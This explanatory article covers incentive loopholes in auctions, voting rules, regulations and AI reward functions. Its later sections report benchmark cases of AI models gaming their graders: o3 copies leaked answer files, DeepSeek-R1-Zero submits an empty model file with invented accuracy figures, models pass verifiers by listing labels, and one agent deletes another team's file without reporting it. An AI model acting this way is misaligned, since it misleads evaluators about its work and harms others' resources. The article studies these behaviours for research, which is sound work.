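# Using AI agents to find loopholes in reward functions, auctions, voting rules and regulations

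## What an incentive loophole is, and how search and proof look for one

An incentive loophole is a move that the rules allow and that benefits whoever makes it, but defeats the rules' purpose. Tax shelters are a well-known example, but loopholes occur wherever a benefit depends on a written rule, including in auctions, school admissions, elections, financial regulation, blockchain protocols and the scoring functions developers use to train AI systems. AI systems can now search for such moves, and mathematicians and computer scientists can sometimes prove that a set of rules allows no profitable move of a given kind.

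Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such rules. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. In a sealed-bid auction, the reports are bids and the outcome is a winner and a price. In an election, the reports are ballots and the outcome is a winning candidate. A participant's utility is a number for how good the outcome is for that participant. For a bidder, it is usually the value of whatever the bidder wins, minus the payment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes a mechanism as two functions of the reports, one that determines the allocation and one that determines the payments. Both functions depend only on the reports, while utility depends on what the participant truly values, so a participant may gain by lying. A misreport is a report that differs from the participant's true preferences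 or values, and a manipulation is a misreport that gives the participant higher utility than a truthful report would.

A loophole need not involve lying. The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Schneier distinguishes a hack from a plain mistake in the rules. A typo in the 2017 US tax law classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. Nobody can use that mistake to pay less tax, so it is not a loophole. A company using the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" loophole exploits the way three countries' tax laws interact by moving its profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries into tax havens.

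Schneier concedes that the definition is subjective, since it depends on what the designers meant. Experimenters need a more objective test. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built simulated regulations under which a language model tries to score well. To decide whether the model has found a loophole, they check whether its plan matches one that regulators later closed or one that the experimenters planted. They do not treat a high score as evidence of a loophole.

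### Rules and the software that runs them

A loophole can exist even when the software implements the rule correctly, so closing it requires changing the rule itself. This distinguishes it from a bug. Suppose that under an auction's rules the winner pays the second-highest bid, but a programming error makes the software charge the lowest bid. A bidder who profits from this has found a bug, which can be fixed by making the code match the rule.

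*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2018) gives translation errors as one reason to check auction software as well as auction theory. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports a small example from a live platform where AI agents earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. The platform had announced a tenfold bonus for steps that lead to further steps. The code typically paid a multiple of 2.85, and only if four conditions held, one of which excluded agents who continued their own work. An agent that relied on the announcement would therefore have optimised for the wrong reward rule. The evidence covers one system over nine days, and the paper's first author runs the platform.

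The distinction between bugs and loopholes matters when choosing a method. A search that tries moves on the running system will find both. A proof about the written rules applies to the running system only if the software implements those rules.

### Strategyproofness and regret

A mechanism is strategyproof if no single participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write `f` for the mechanism, `true_i` for the true preferences of participant i, `lie_i` for any other report that i could make, and `others` for the reports of everyone else. The condition is

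```
u_i(f(true_i, others)) ≥ u_i(f(lie_i, others))
```

for every participant, every true preference, every lie and every combination of reports by the others. The utility `u_i` on both sides is the one that i's true preferences give. Economists also call this property dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

The "for every" requirement is demanding. In an auction of one item with three bidders, where bids and values are whole dollars from 0 to 100, each bidder has 101 possible true values, 100 possible lies for each value, and 101 × 101 possible combinations of rival bids. This means about 103 million separate inequalities must all hold for each bidder.

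Regret measures how badly the condition fails. For a given set of true preferences and rival reports, it is the most that a participant could gain by the best misreport, compared with telling the truth:

```
regret_i = max over all reports r of u_i(f(r, others)) − u_i(f(true_i, others))
```

Regret is never negative, because the truth is one of the possible reports, and it is zero everywhere in a strategyproof mechanism. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, made regret central to designing auctions with neural networks. They average regret over randomly drawn bidders, and they note that the average is zero exactly when the auction is strategyproof, provided the distribution covers every region of possible values. An auction with small but nonzero regret can be manipulated, but only for a small gain.

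### One bidder, two auctions

A bidder values an item at 10, and the highest rival bid is 7. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction, which is 7 if this bidder wins. The bidder's gain depends on the bid as follows.

| Bid | Gain in a first-price auction | Gain in a second-price auction |
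|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 (the truth) | 0 | 3 |
| 12 | −2 | 3 |

In the first-price auction, bidding honestly earns nothing, and a bid of 8 earns 2. A bid just above 7 would earn almost 3, so the regret from bidding honestly is 3, to within the smallest bid increment. Bidding below one's value, called shading, cannot help in the second-price auction. A bid of 8 wins the same item at the same price of 7, and a bid of 5 loses the auction and forgoes a gain of 3.

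For the general proof, let v be the bidder's value and p the highest rival bid. The bidder cannot influence p, so the only possible results are winning, worth v − p, and losing, worth 0.

- If v is above p, winning is the better result, and a truthful bid wins.
- If v is below p, losing is the better result, and a truthful bid loses.
- If v equals p, both results are worth 0 and the bid makes no difference.

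The truthful bid therefore always secures the better of the two possible results, so no lie can do better. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) traces the key step to the economist William Vickrey's original 1961 argument, and explains to AI bidders that their own bid determines whether they win, while the others' bids determine what they pay. A textbook version of the proof handles overbidding with the phrase "by symmetric argument", which is too imprecise for a computer, so Kerber and colleagues spelled out the cases before checking the proof by machine.

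The proof assumes that the bidder cares only about value minus payment, that the seller charges the price set by the rules, and that the bidder acts alone under one name. It therefore does not cover collusion or false identities.

Shading in a first-price auction is a manipulation in the sense defined above, but it is hardly a loophole, because sellers expect it. Garrido-Merchán analyzes the case of two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. The bidder with the higher value still wins, and the seller collects 1/3 on average, the same as in a second-price auction, so the auction still serves its purpose. The Double Irish is a loophole but not a manipulation, since it doesn't require the company to misstate its preferences. Manipulations and loopholes therefore overlap only partly, and a proof of strategyproofness,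 which rules out manipulations, can still leave loopholes open.

The same two bidders show why the definition includes "whatever the others report". Suppose the seller builds the halving into the rules, so that the highest report wins and the winner pays half of it. If the rival reports honestly, reporting honestly is now the best policy on average. But a bidder with a value of 0.8 who learned that the rival had reported 0.6 could report 0.61, still win, and pay 0.305 instead of 0.4. Economists call the weaker, on-average property Bayesian incentive compatibility. In an auction that has it, a bidder with good information about the others can still gain by misreporting.

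### A reward function is a mechanism too

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function assigns a number to each action, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The policy is the rule being trained, which chooses an action in each situation. Here it is usually a language model, and its actions are the text and commands it produces. The grader is the program or model that turns this output into a reward.

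A reward function is a mechanism with a single participant. The policy's output is the report, and the reward is the payoff. Garrido-Merchán matches the reward function to the payment rule and the developer's specification to the outcome the designer wants. Reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, corresponds to a failure of incentive compatibility. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes a related comparison with employment contracts, which cannot specify in advance what the worker should do in every situation.

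The analogy with auctions is imperfect because an honest bidder reports a value they had before the auction started, and a policy has no such private fact to report. The closest equivalent to honesty is doing the task as the developer intended, so the strategyproofness condition becomes that no behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour. This is much harder to prove than the auction result. A bidder's possible lies form a range of numbers, while a language model's possible outputs include every program and essay it could write, and no formula defines which behaviour is intended. Training is also a search through those outputs, so a developer who trains hard against a flawed grader is unintentionally searching for exploits.

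*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) proves that some distortion follows whenever a grader measures only part of what matters. In its model, an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities of its work. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the grader, rather than the developer's real priorities, drives the system's behaviour. If a quality is worth w to the developer and the grader rewards it at a rate r, the system acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. A quality that the grader does not measure gets a weight of only (1 − λ)w, so the system shifts effort away from it.

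For example, suppose accuracy and clarity are equally important, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The grader measures only accuracy and rewards it at its true worth, and λ is one half. The ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the system spends 80% on accuracy and 20% on clarity, so the developer loses about 5% of the achievable quality. The proof covers any grader that fits the model. It predicts where quality will fall short, but finding an output that fools the grader requires search.

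### Witness and guarantee

Strategyproofness is a claim about every case, so one counterexample refutes it. An exploit search is any procedure that looks for such a counterexample, called a witness, by trying moves to see whether they are profitable. For example, a witness might be a case where a bidder values the item at 10, faces a rival bid of 7, and gains 2 by bidding 8 instead of 10. Anyone can check a witness, however the search found it, by running the mechanism twice, once with the truth and once with the lie. Unreliable methods are therefore usable for searching, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check.

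A claimed loophole in an auction or voting rule can be checked by calculating the outcome, but one in a statute cannot. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay of May 2026, Schneier expects models that find software vulnerabilities to be equally good at finding tax loopholes. He also expects them to produce many tricks that don't work, which attorneys and accountants would have to weed out. Liu and colleagues score their simulated regulations with another language model, and human annotators accepted that model's reading of which actions a plan contained in about 90% of sampled cases. A loophole identified this way is therefore less certain than one found in an auction.

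A proof establishes the inequality for all cases at once. A certificate is either such a proof or an exhaustive computer check that a property holds for every case within a stated model. It covers only that model, so a certificate for two bidders and whole-dollar bids does not establish the property for three bidders. A separate argument can sometimes extend the result. Kerber and colleagues describe results in which a computer checks every possibility in a small base case and a handwritten induction extends the result to every size.

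A proof can instead show that manipulations must exist, as the impossibility theorem for voting does for nearly all voting rules with three or more candidates. The theorem doesn't identify which ballot a particular voter should cast. The benchmark in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can find such a ballot in a given manipulable election. A failed attempt to prove a mechanism sound doesn't show that it has a loophole, because the mechanism may be sound but the proof hard to find.

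Searches differ in how they pick the moves to try:

- Enumeration tries every possible report. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues keep their elections small enough for this, and a voter ranking four candidates has only 24 possible ballots. For larger problems the count explodes. With 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items, one bidder has 10^30 reports to choose from.
- Gradient search starts from random misreports and nudges each one repeatedly in the direction that raises the bidder's utility, keeping the best it reaches. It needs a mechanism whose outcomes vary smoothly with the bids, such as an auction that a neural network computes.
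- Reinforcement learning trains a policy with the profit from the move as its reward, so that attempts that paid off shape the later ones.
- Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate strategies, recombines and alters them, and retains the ones that score well.
- A language model can simply read the rules and propose moves, once or many times over, with or without feedback on what worked.

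Liu and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same 32 sets of real regulations, after removing the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. With equal numbers of attempts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of those loopholes, sampling many answers in a single pass found 54%, evolutionary search found 53%, and repeated prompting with feedback found 43%.

### What an empty search is worth

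If a search finds no loophole, the strength of the evidence that none exists depends on how the searcher chose the cases and how thoroughly the search covered each one.

Take the favourable situation first. A researcher draws 1,000 cases at random, say 1,000 elections, and in each one a computer tries every possible ballot. None contains a manipulation. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a small trial records no side effects, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the answer. If a fraction π of all cases is manipulable, the chance of drawing n cases in a row without meeting one is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives the largest fraction that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

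```
π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

The upper bound is approximately 3 divided by n, so for n = 1,000, at most about 0.3% of cases drawn in this way are manipulable.

This calculation limits how common manipulations are but doesn't show whether any exist. If one case in a million is manipulable, 1,000 random draws will miss it 99.9% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million draws that find no manipulation, and no finite number of draws lowers it to zero. Even a 0.3% limit would allow up to 3,000 manipulable auctions a day on a platform that runs a million, and the calculation doesn't limit how much each one could cost.

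The limit applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled, whereas participants choose their actions deliberately. Cases that almost never arise by chance can therefore become routine once someone profits from them. For example, a bidder who discovers that a mechanism fails when two bids tie will try to cause a tie.

Thoroughness is harder to establish in practice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to check how carefully a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero, and the same arithmetic shows why. If a search detects an existing manipulation only half the time, the limit doubles to 0.6%, and if it detects one only a tenth of the time, the limit rises to 3%. Usually nobody knows the detection rate, although experiments with planted or historical loopholes can estimate it for similar loopholes.

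Any gain that gradient search finds is real, so its result is a lower bound on the true regret, but researchers have often reported it as the regret itself. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined several neural-network auctions of this type. One of them, RegretFormer, had an estimated regret of about 0.005 under its own default search, which starts from a single random misreport. Searching the same auction with settings from a different auction network, with 300 starting points and much smaller steps, raised the estimate to 0.144, some 28 times higher.

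A search that finds no loophole guarantees that the model has none only if it has covered every case in the model and every report in each case. For the three bidders with whole-dollar bids, a computer can check all 103 million inequalities per bidder, and if none fails, the result is a certificate for that auction. With ten items added and a fine grid of bids, the same procedure would never finish.

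## Reward functions and automated graders

Developers can rarely write down everything they want from an AI system, so they train it on a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. For example, a grader that runs a program on twenty test cases is a proxy for whether the program works. An incomplete proxy can still be safe to optimise if raising a policy's proxy score never lowers its true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that when policies may choose actions at random, the only proxies with this property are those that give every policy the same score and those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

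### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The value J of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

```
J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π)   and   J_true(π′) < J_true(π)
```

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged does not violate this condition. A reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order.

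Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Cleaning each room has a true value of 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean each room or leave it alone, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy is unhackable. Ignoring the kitchen can make policies tie but never reverses their order, because the kitchen is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. It gives a score of 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning only the other two rooms, though the true values are 1 and 2 respectively.

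If the robot can randomise, the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable, although it was safe for the original eight policies and neither reward function has changed. A policy that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both reward functions. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

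The general proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action, which for the robot means the probability of cleaning each of the three rooms. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with weights (1, 1, 1) for the true reward and (1, 1, 0) for the proxy, which leaves out the kitchen. Unless one set of weights is a positive multiple of the other, some change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. For example, if a robot that cleans every room half the time raises its probability of cleaning the attic to 0.6 and lowers its probability of cleaning the kitchen to 0.3, the proxy value rises from 1.0 to 1.1 and the true value falls from 1.5 to 1.4.

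In a general environment, visit counts replace the cleaning probabilities. These are the average number of times a policy takes each action in each situation, with later times counting for less. A policy's value is still a weighted sum of these counts. The argument needs only a set of policies that allows small changes in every direction, so the proxy can still fail when we consider only good policies. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds for the policies within any fixed distance of the best score, and for policies that are almost deterministic.

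For finite sets of policies, the result reverses, and every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward's weights gradually until two policies are about to swap places in the ranking. At that point they tie, so the altered reward function has lost a distinction without reversing any. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a weighted sum can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any proxy would be equivalent to the true reward, reverse its ranking or be trivial.

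The finite case is of limited help in practice. A language model picks its words by sampling, so its possible policies form a continuum. Even where a safe proxy exists, a plausible-looking one may fail. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. But if the kitchen's true worth is 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (true worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true worth 3).

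Unhackability is a stronger requirement than the analogue of strategyproofness described earlier, which requires only that no behaviour earn more than the intended one. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier result that, for any desired behaviour, some reward function makes it optimal. They still require the whole ranking of policies to be right, because training passes through a long series of imperfect policies and often stops short of the best one. If a proxy is correct only about which policy is best, training on it can lead to worse policies along the way.

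*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' definition clearly too restrictive. It argues for first judging whether the proxy was reasonable, and then setting a level of true reward below which behaviour counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Under their definition, a single reversal makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the policy. For example, a policy that scored poorly on a dishwashing proxy but had enormous true value because it solved climate change would count against the proxy, though they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The theorem shows that reversals exist but doesn't predict which of them training will find.

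### Which loophole a policy finds first

When no program can check an answer, developers often use a second language model as a judge to compare the policy's answer with a reference solution. Some judges have flaws, such as accepting a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether an audit before training can predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

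Their answer starts from how reinforcement learning works. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The exposure of a pattern is therefore

```
exposure = N × p × FPR
```

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards to expect per step at the start of training.

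In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step, and two patterns competed. In 2.13% of responses, the policy boasted that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this on 61% of problems. In only 0.59% of responses, it claimed that the answer was correct and provable without showing any working, but the judge accepted this on 90% of problems.

```
boast:        256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded responses per step
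empty claim:  256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewarded responses per step
```

Someone auditing only the judge would have worried most about the empty claim, but the policy exploited the boast first. It did so at step 60, within the window of 44 to 153 steps that the experimenters had recorded before training.

The full experiment covered 14 patterns and seven judges. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to each problem, here eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The original model almost never produced the patterns, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them in a short round of fine-tuning before the main training, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and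 rotated the rates so that each pattern was planted at a different rate in each version. Because the rates did not depend on the judge's weaknesses, they could separate the effect of how often the policy initially produced a pattern from the effect of the judge's errors.

A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong answers that fit it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only two. The delay before exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as expected if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to take over.

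Exploitation also seems to require a minimum exposure. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Because this threshold is the lowest exposure at which exploitation occurred with the first four judges, the other three judges are a fairer test. With those three, the threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs.

High exposure is not enough, however. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy ones, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 went nowhere. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread, so a reward counts for more when few other answers in the group earn one. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets a weight of

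```
√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )
```

The weight is about 1.9 at q = 0.2, which is typical of the hard problems, and about 0.7 at q = 0.64, which is typical of the easy ones. A fake answer to a hard problem is often the only "success" in its group, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy could exploit it. One fine-tuned judge scored 0.979 on a balanced set of the policy's real answers, compared with 0.933 for the original model. On the hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model.

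The evidence is limited to one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems with whole-number answers. The experimenters already knew all 14 patterns, but a larger model may invent patterns that nobody thought to measure. Planted strings appeared in about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, though the predictions also held in six further runs with only two patterns, which together appeared in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In three of those six runs, another pattern with a starting exposure of 0.9 to 1.5 later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often.

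In three control runs, Lyu and colleagues trained an unseeded policy against the most vulnerable judge, which accepted the empty claim on 90% of problems. No hacking appeared in 300 steps. A developer who saw only those runs might have concluded that the judge was sound.

### How often finished models exploit graders

Several benchmarks measure how often trained models exploit graders. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek a sandbox with a command line and asked them to do multi-step jobs such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. Every job had an honest solution and some tempting shortcuts. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the right answer, and a separate rule-based program searched the command log for six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers, editing the scoring code and faking intermediate files.

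In one episode, OpenAI's o3 had to extract matching entries from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. Instead, the model listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers left over from the grader, and copied the answers in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a classifier. It read the checking script, saw that the script never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, the model described this as prioritising a valid submission under time pressure.

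Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and pretraining, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning and V3's mainly of imitating examples, so the gap is consistent with reinforcement learning teaching models to exploit graders. But the two models' entire later training differed, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 140 more within chains. If all 180 attempts count and are independent, Sonnet 4.5's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, by the same arithmetic as for empty searches. Thaman also found that models with rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited more on harder versions.

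Much of this behaviour depended on loopholes that were easy to exploit. Simple hardening, such as removing the grader's files from the sandbox, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 88%) without reducing task success. Once the leaked file was removed, the same agent solved the log task without cheating.

Thaman's rules can detect only the exploits they were written for. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid some of the guesswork by planting the loopholes themselves. They gave models text games such as Wordle and a small file system containing a hidden file with the solution, or source code with an exploitable bug. In two-player games, the model could find the opponent's instructions and read or edit them. Software recorded whether the model used a planted loophole. Twelve models played 21 games, in sequences of three,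 and on average a model used a planted loophole in 17.2% of sequences. GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5%.

The averages hide large differences between loopholes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden solution in 1.8% of sequences and never read or edited the opponent's instructions, but it exploited the buggy code in 36%. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% and edited them in 5.7%. A low rate on one type of loophole is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another. The count may also be slightly too high, because opening the hidden solution file counts as a hack even if the model doesn't use the solution.

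In further experiments with five of the models, harder games led to more hacking in most cases. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less. In a run of ten Wordle games with a shared memory, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can also spread from one agent to another, which matters for patching. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since applied the planting method to realistic coding and command-line tasks, partly to test whether a prompt can prevent exploits that it doesn't describe.

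Evaluators who plant loopholes can count exploits of those loopholes exactly, but not any others. To catch cheating they didn't plan for, they need something that reads the whole record of a run. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model for this and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами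 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

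Cheating rates differ by a factor of more than 70 between models released within months of each other, so a capable model doesn't inevitably have a high rate. These rates can't be compared with those of Thaman or of Roth and colleagues, because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly. Its definition covers tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes an agent that had to free space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That is careless or worse, but unlike the case of the empty model file, it doesn't depend on a flaw in a grader. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge what it counted as cheating.

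### Exact graders and the properties they check

Model-based judges accept things like a lone "{", so one remedy is to check answers with an ordinary program wherever possible, which reduces errors. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a grader for agents that operate a simulated phone. The grader compares rigid details such as contact identifiers exactly, and uses a language model only to check free text such as the wording of a message. On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those it passed were successful, compared with 53% for a grader that relied on a language model alone. However, both figures come from a fixed sample, and the judge with 0.979 accuracy in Lyu and colleagues' experiment also looked good on a fixed sample.

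Using an exact program as the grader fixes only errors that resemble bugs, such as accepting "{" as correct. It still leaves a loophole wherever the program's criterion captures only part of what the developer wanted.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models exploited a grader meant to test whether they could infer a general rule. They gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule distinguishing them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The grader was a logic program that checked whether the proposed rule labelled every given train correctly. Some models instead listed the trains' labels (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on), which passed because every label was correct. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule by defining an eastbound train as one that contains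 car 0_1 or one of several other individually named cars.

Helff and colleagues detected such answers by renaming all the trains and cars, keeping their colours and other attributes, and checking each answer again. The renaming breaks an answer that lists names but not a real rule, such as one about red cars. Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 Nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check and failed the renamed one, and GPT-5 gave four. GPT-5 Mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium setting and more than 80 at the highest, so some of the extra reasoning went into shortcuts. Most shortcuts came on the harder tasks, as in the other benchmarks.

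Models that had not been trained by reinforcement learning against automatic checkers produced no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained, so their own training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one against the original check and one against the renamed check. With the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250, then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared in the copy trained against the renamed check.

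The renamed check is better but incomplete. Renaming doesn't change the trains' attributes, so an answer could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one in full, with the colour and length of every car. It would pass both checks as long as no westbound train matched a description. The task also asks for a minimal rule, and a length limit would exclude most such answers, but the developer has to think of adding one.

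A developer needs to know how much the checked property differs from the intended one, but this is usually impossible to measure because nobody can compute the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the true reward can be computed. The task uses access rules that determine whether to allow or block an AI agent's request based on ten features, such as the requested tool and the agent's level of authorisation. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision. A model has to explain a decision by citing those features. Its true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, and recall, the share of the necessary features that it cited.

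The experimenters then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately flawed graders and also recorded the true reward. One grader checked whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the decision, and the sufficiency grader gives such an answer full marks. By the true measure, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, for a harmonic mean of about 0.55. Over the training run, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact true reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

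A second flawed grader checked only whether the model named the right decision. Comparing final answers this way is the usual approach in mathematics and coding. The model nearly always named the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score fell slightly, to 0.714, even though the grader's check was exact and the model did not exploit it.

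The language-model judge did no harm in this experiment, but its task was narrow. It only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and exact code computed the score from those features. The Gaia2 grader similarly uses its language model only for free text. By contrast, the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested had to decide on their own whether an answer was correct.

Arunkumar and colleagues could predict these outcomes before training by auditing the graders. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each grader scored the worse of two higher, counting a tie as half. The rate was 21% for the sufficiency grader and 50%, no better than a coin toss, for the grader that checked only the decision. Graders that scored explanations too generously on average encouraged padding, while random errors in reading the cited features only weakened the training. Training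 on the sufficiency grader produced a lower true score than training on the exact reward in all ten replication runs, and clearly so in seven, but the audit could not explain how the size of the loss varied. The audit also requires examples whose true quality is known. A computer can supply these for access rules, but people would have to grade essays or business plans, and they would make errors of their own.

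## AI agents as bidders and applicants in auctions and matching markets

An AI system's exploits are easier to identify in auctions and matching markets than in reward functions. Experimenters assign each participant its true values or preferences, so they can calculate the gain from any misreport. Economists also know in advance which rules make misreporting profitable. Experimenters can therefore test whether an AI participant finds the profitable misreport under those rules and whether it reports truthfully under the others.

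Honest behaviour means different things in these two tests. A bidder who reports truthfully in a second-price auction has not missed a profitable lie, whereas an honest participant under a rule that rewards lying has either overlooked an exploit or declined to use it.

### Gaining by asking for less

The second-price auction's guarantee that bidding one's true value is the best strategy can fail when a bidder wants more than one unit. Suppose a seller offers two identical units, and the two highest bids each win a unit at the price of the highest losing bid. Bidder A values a first unit at 10 and a second at 9. Bidder B wants only one unit and values it at 8.

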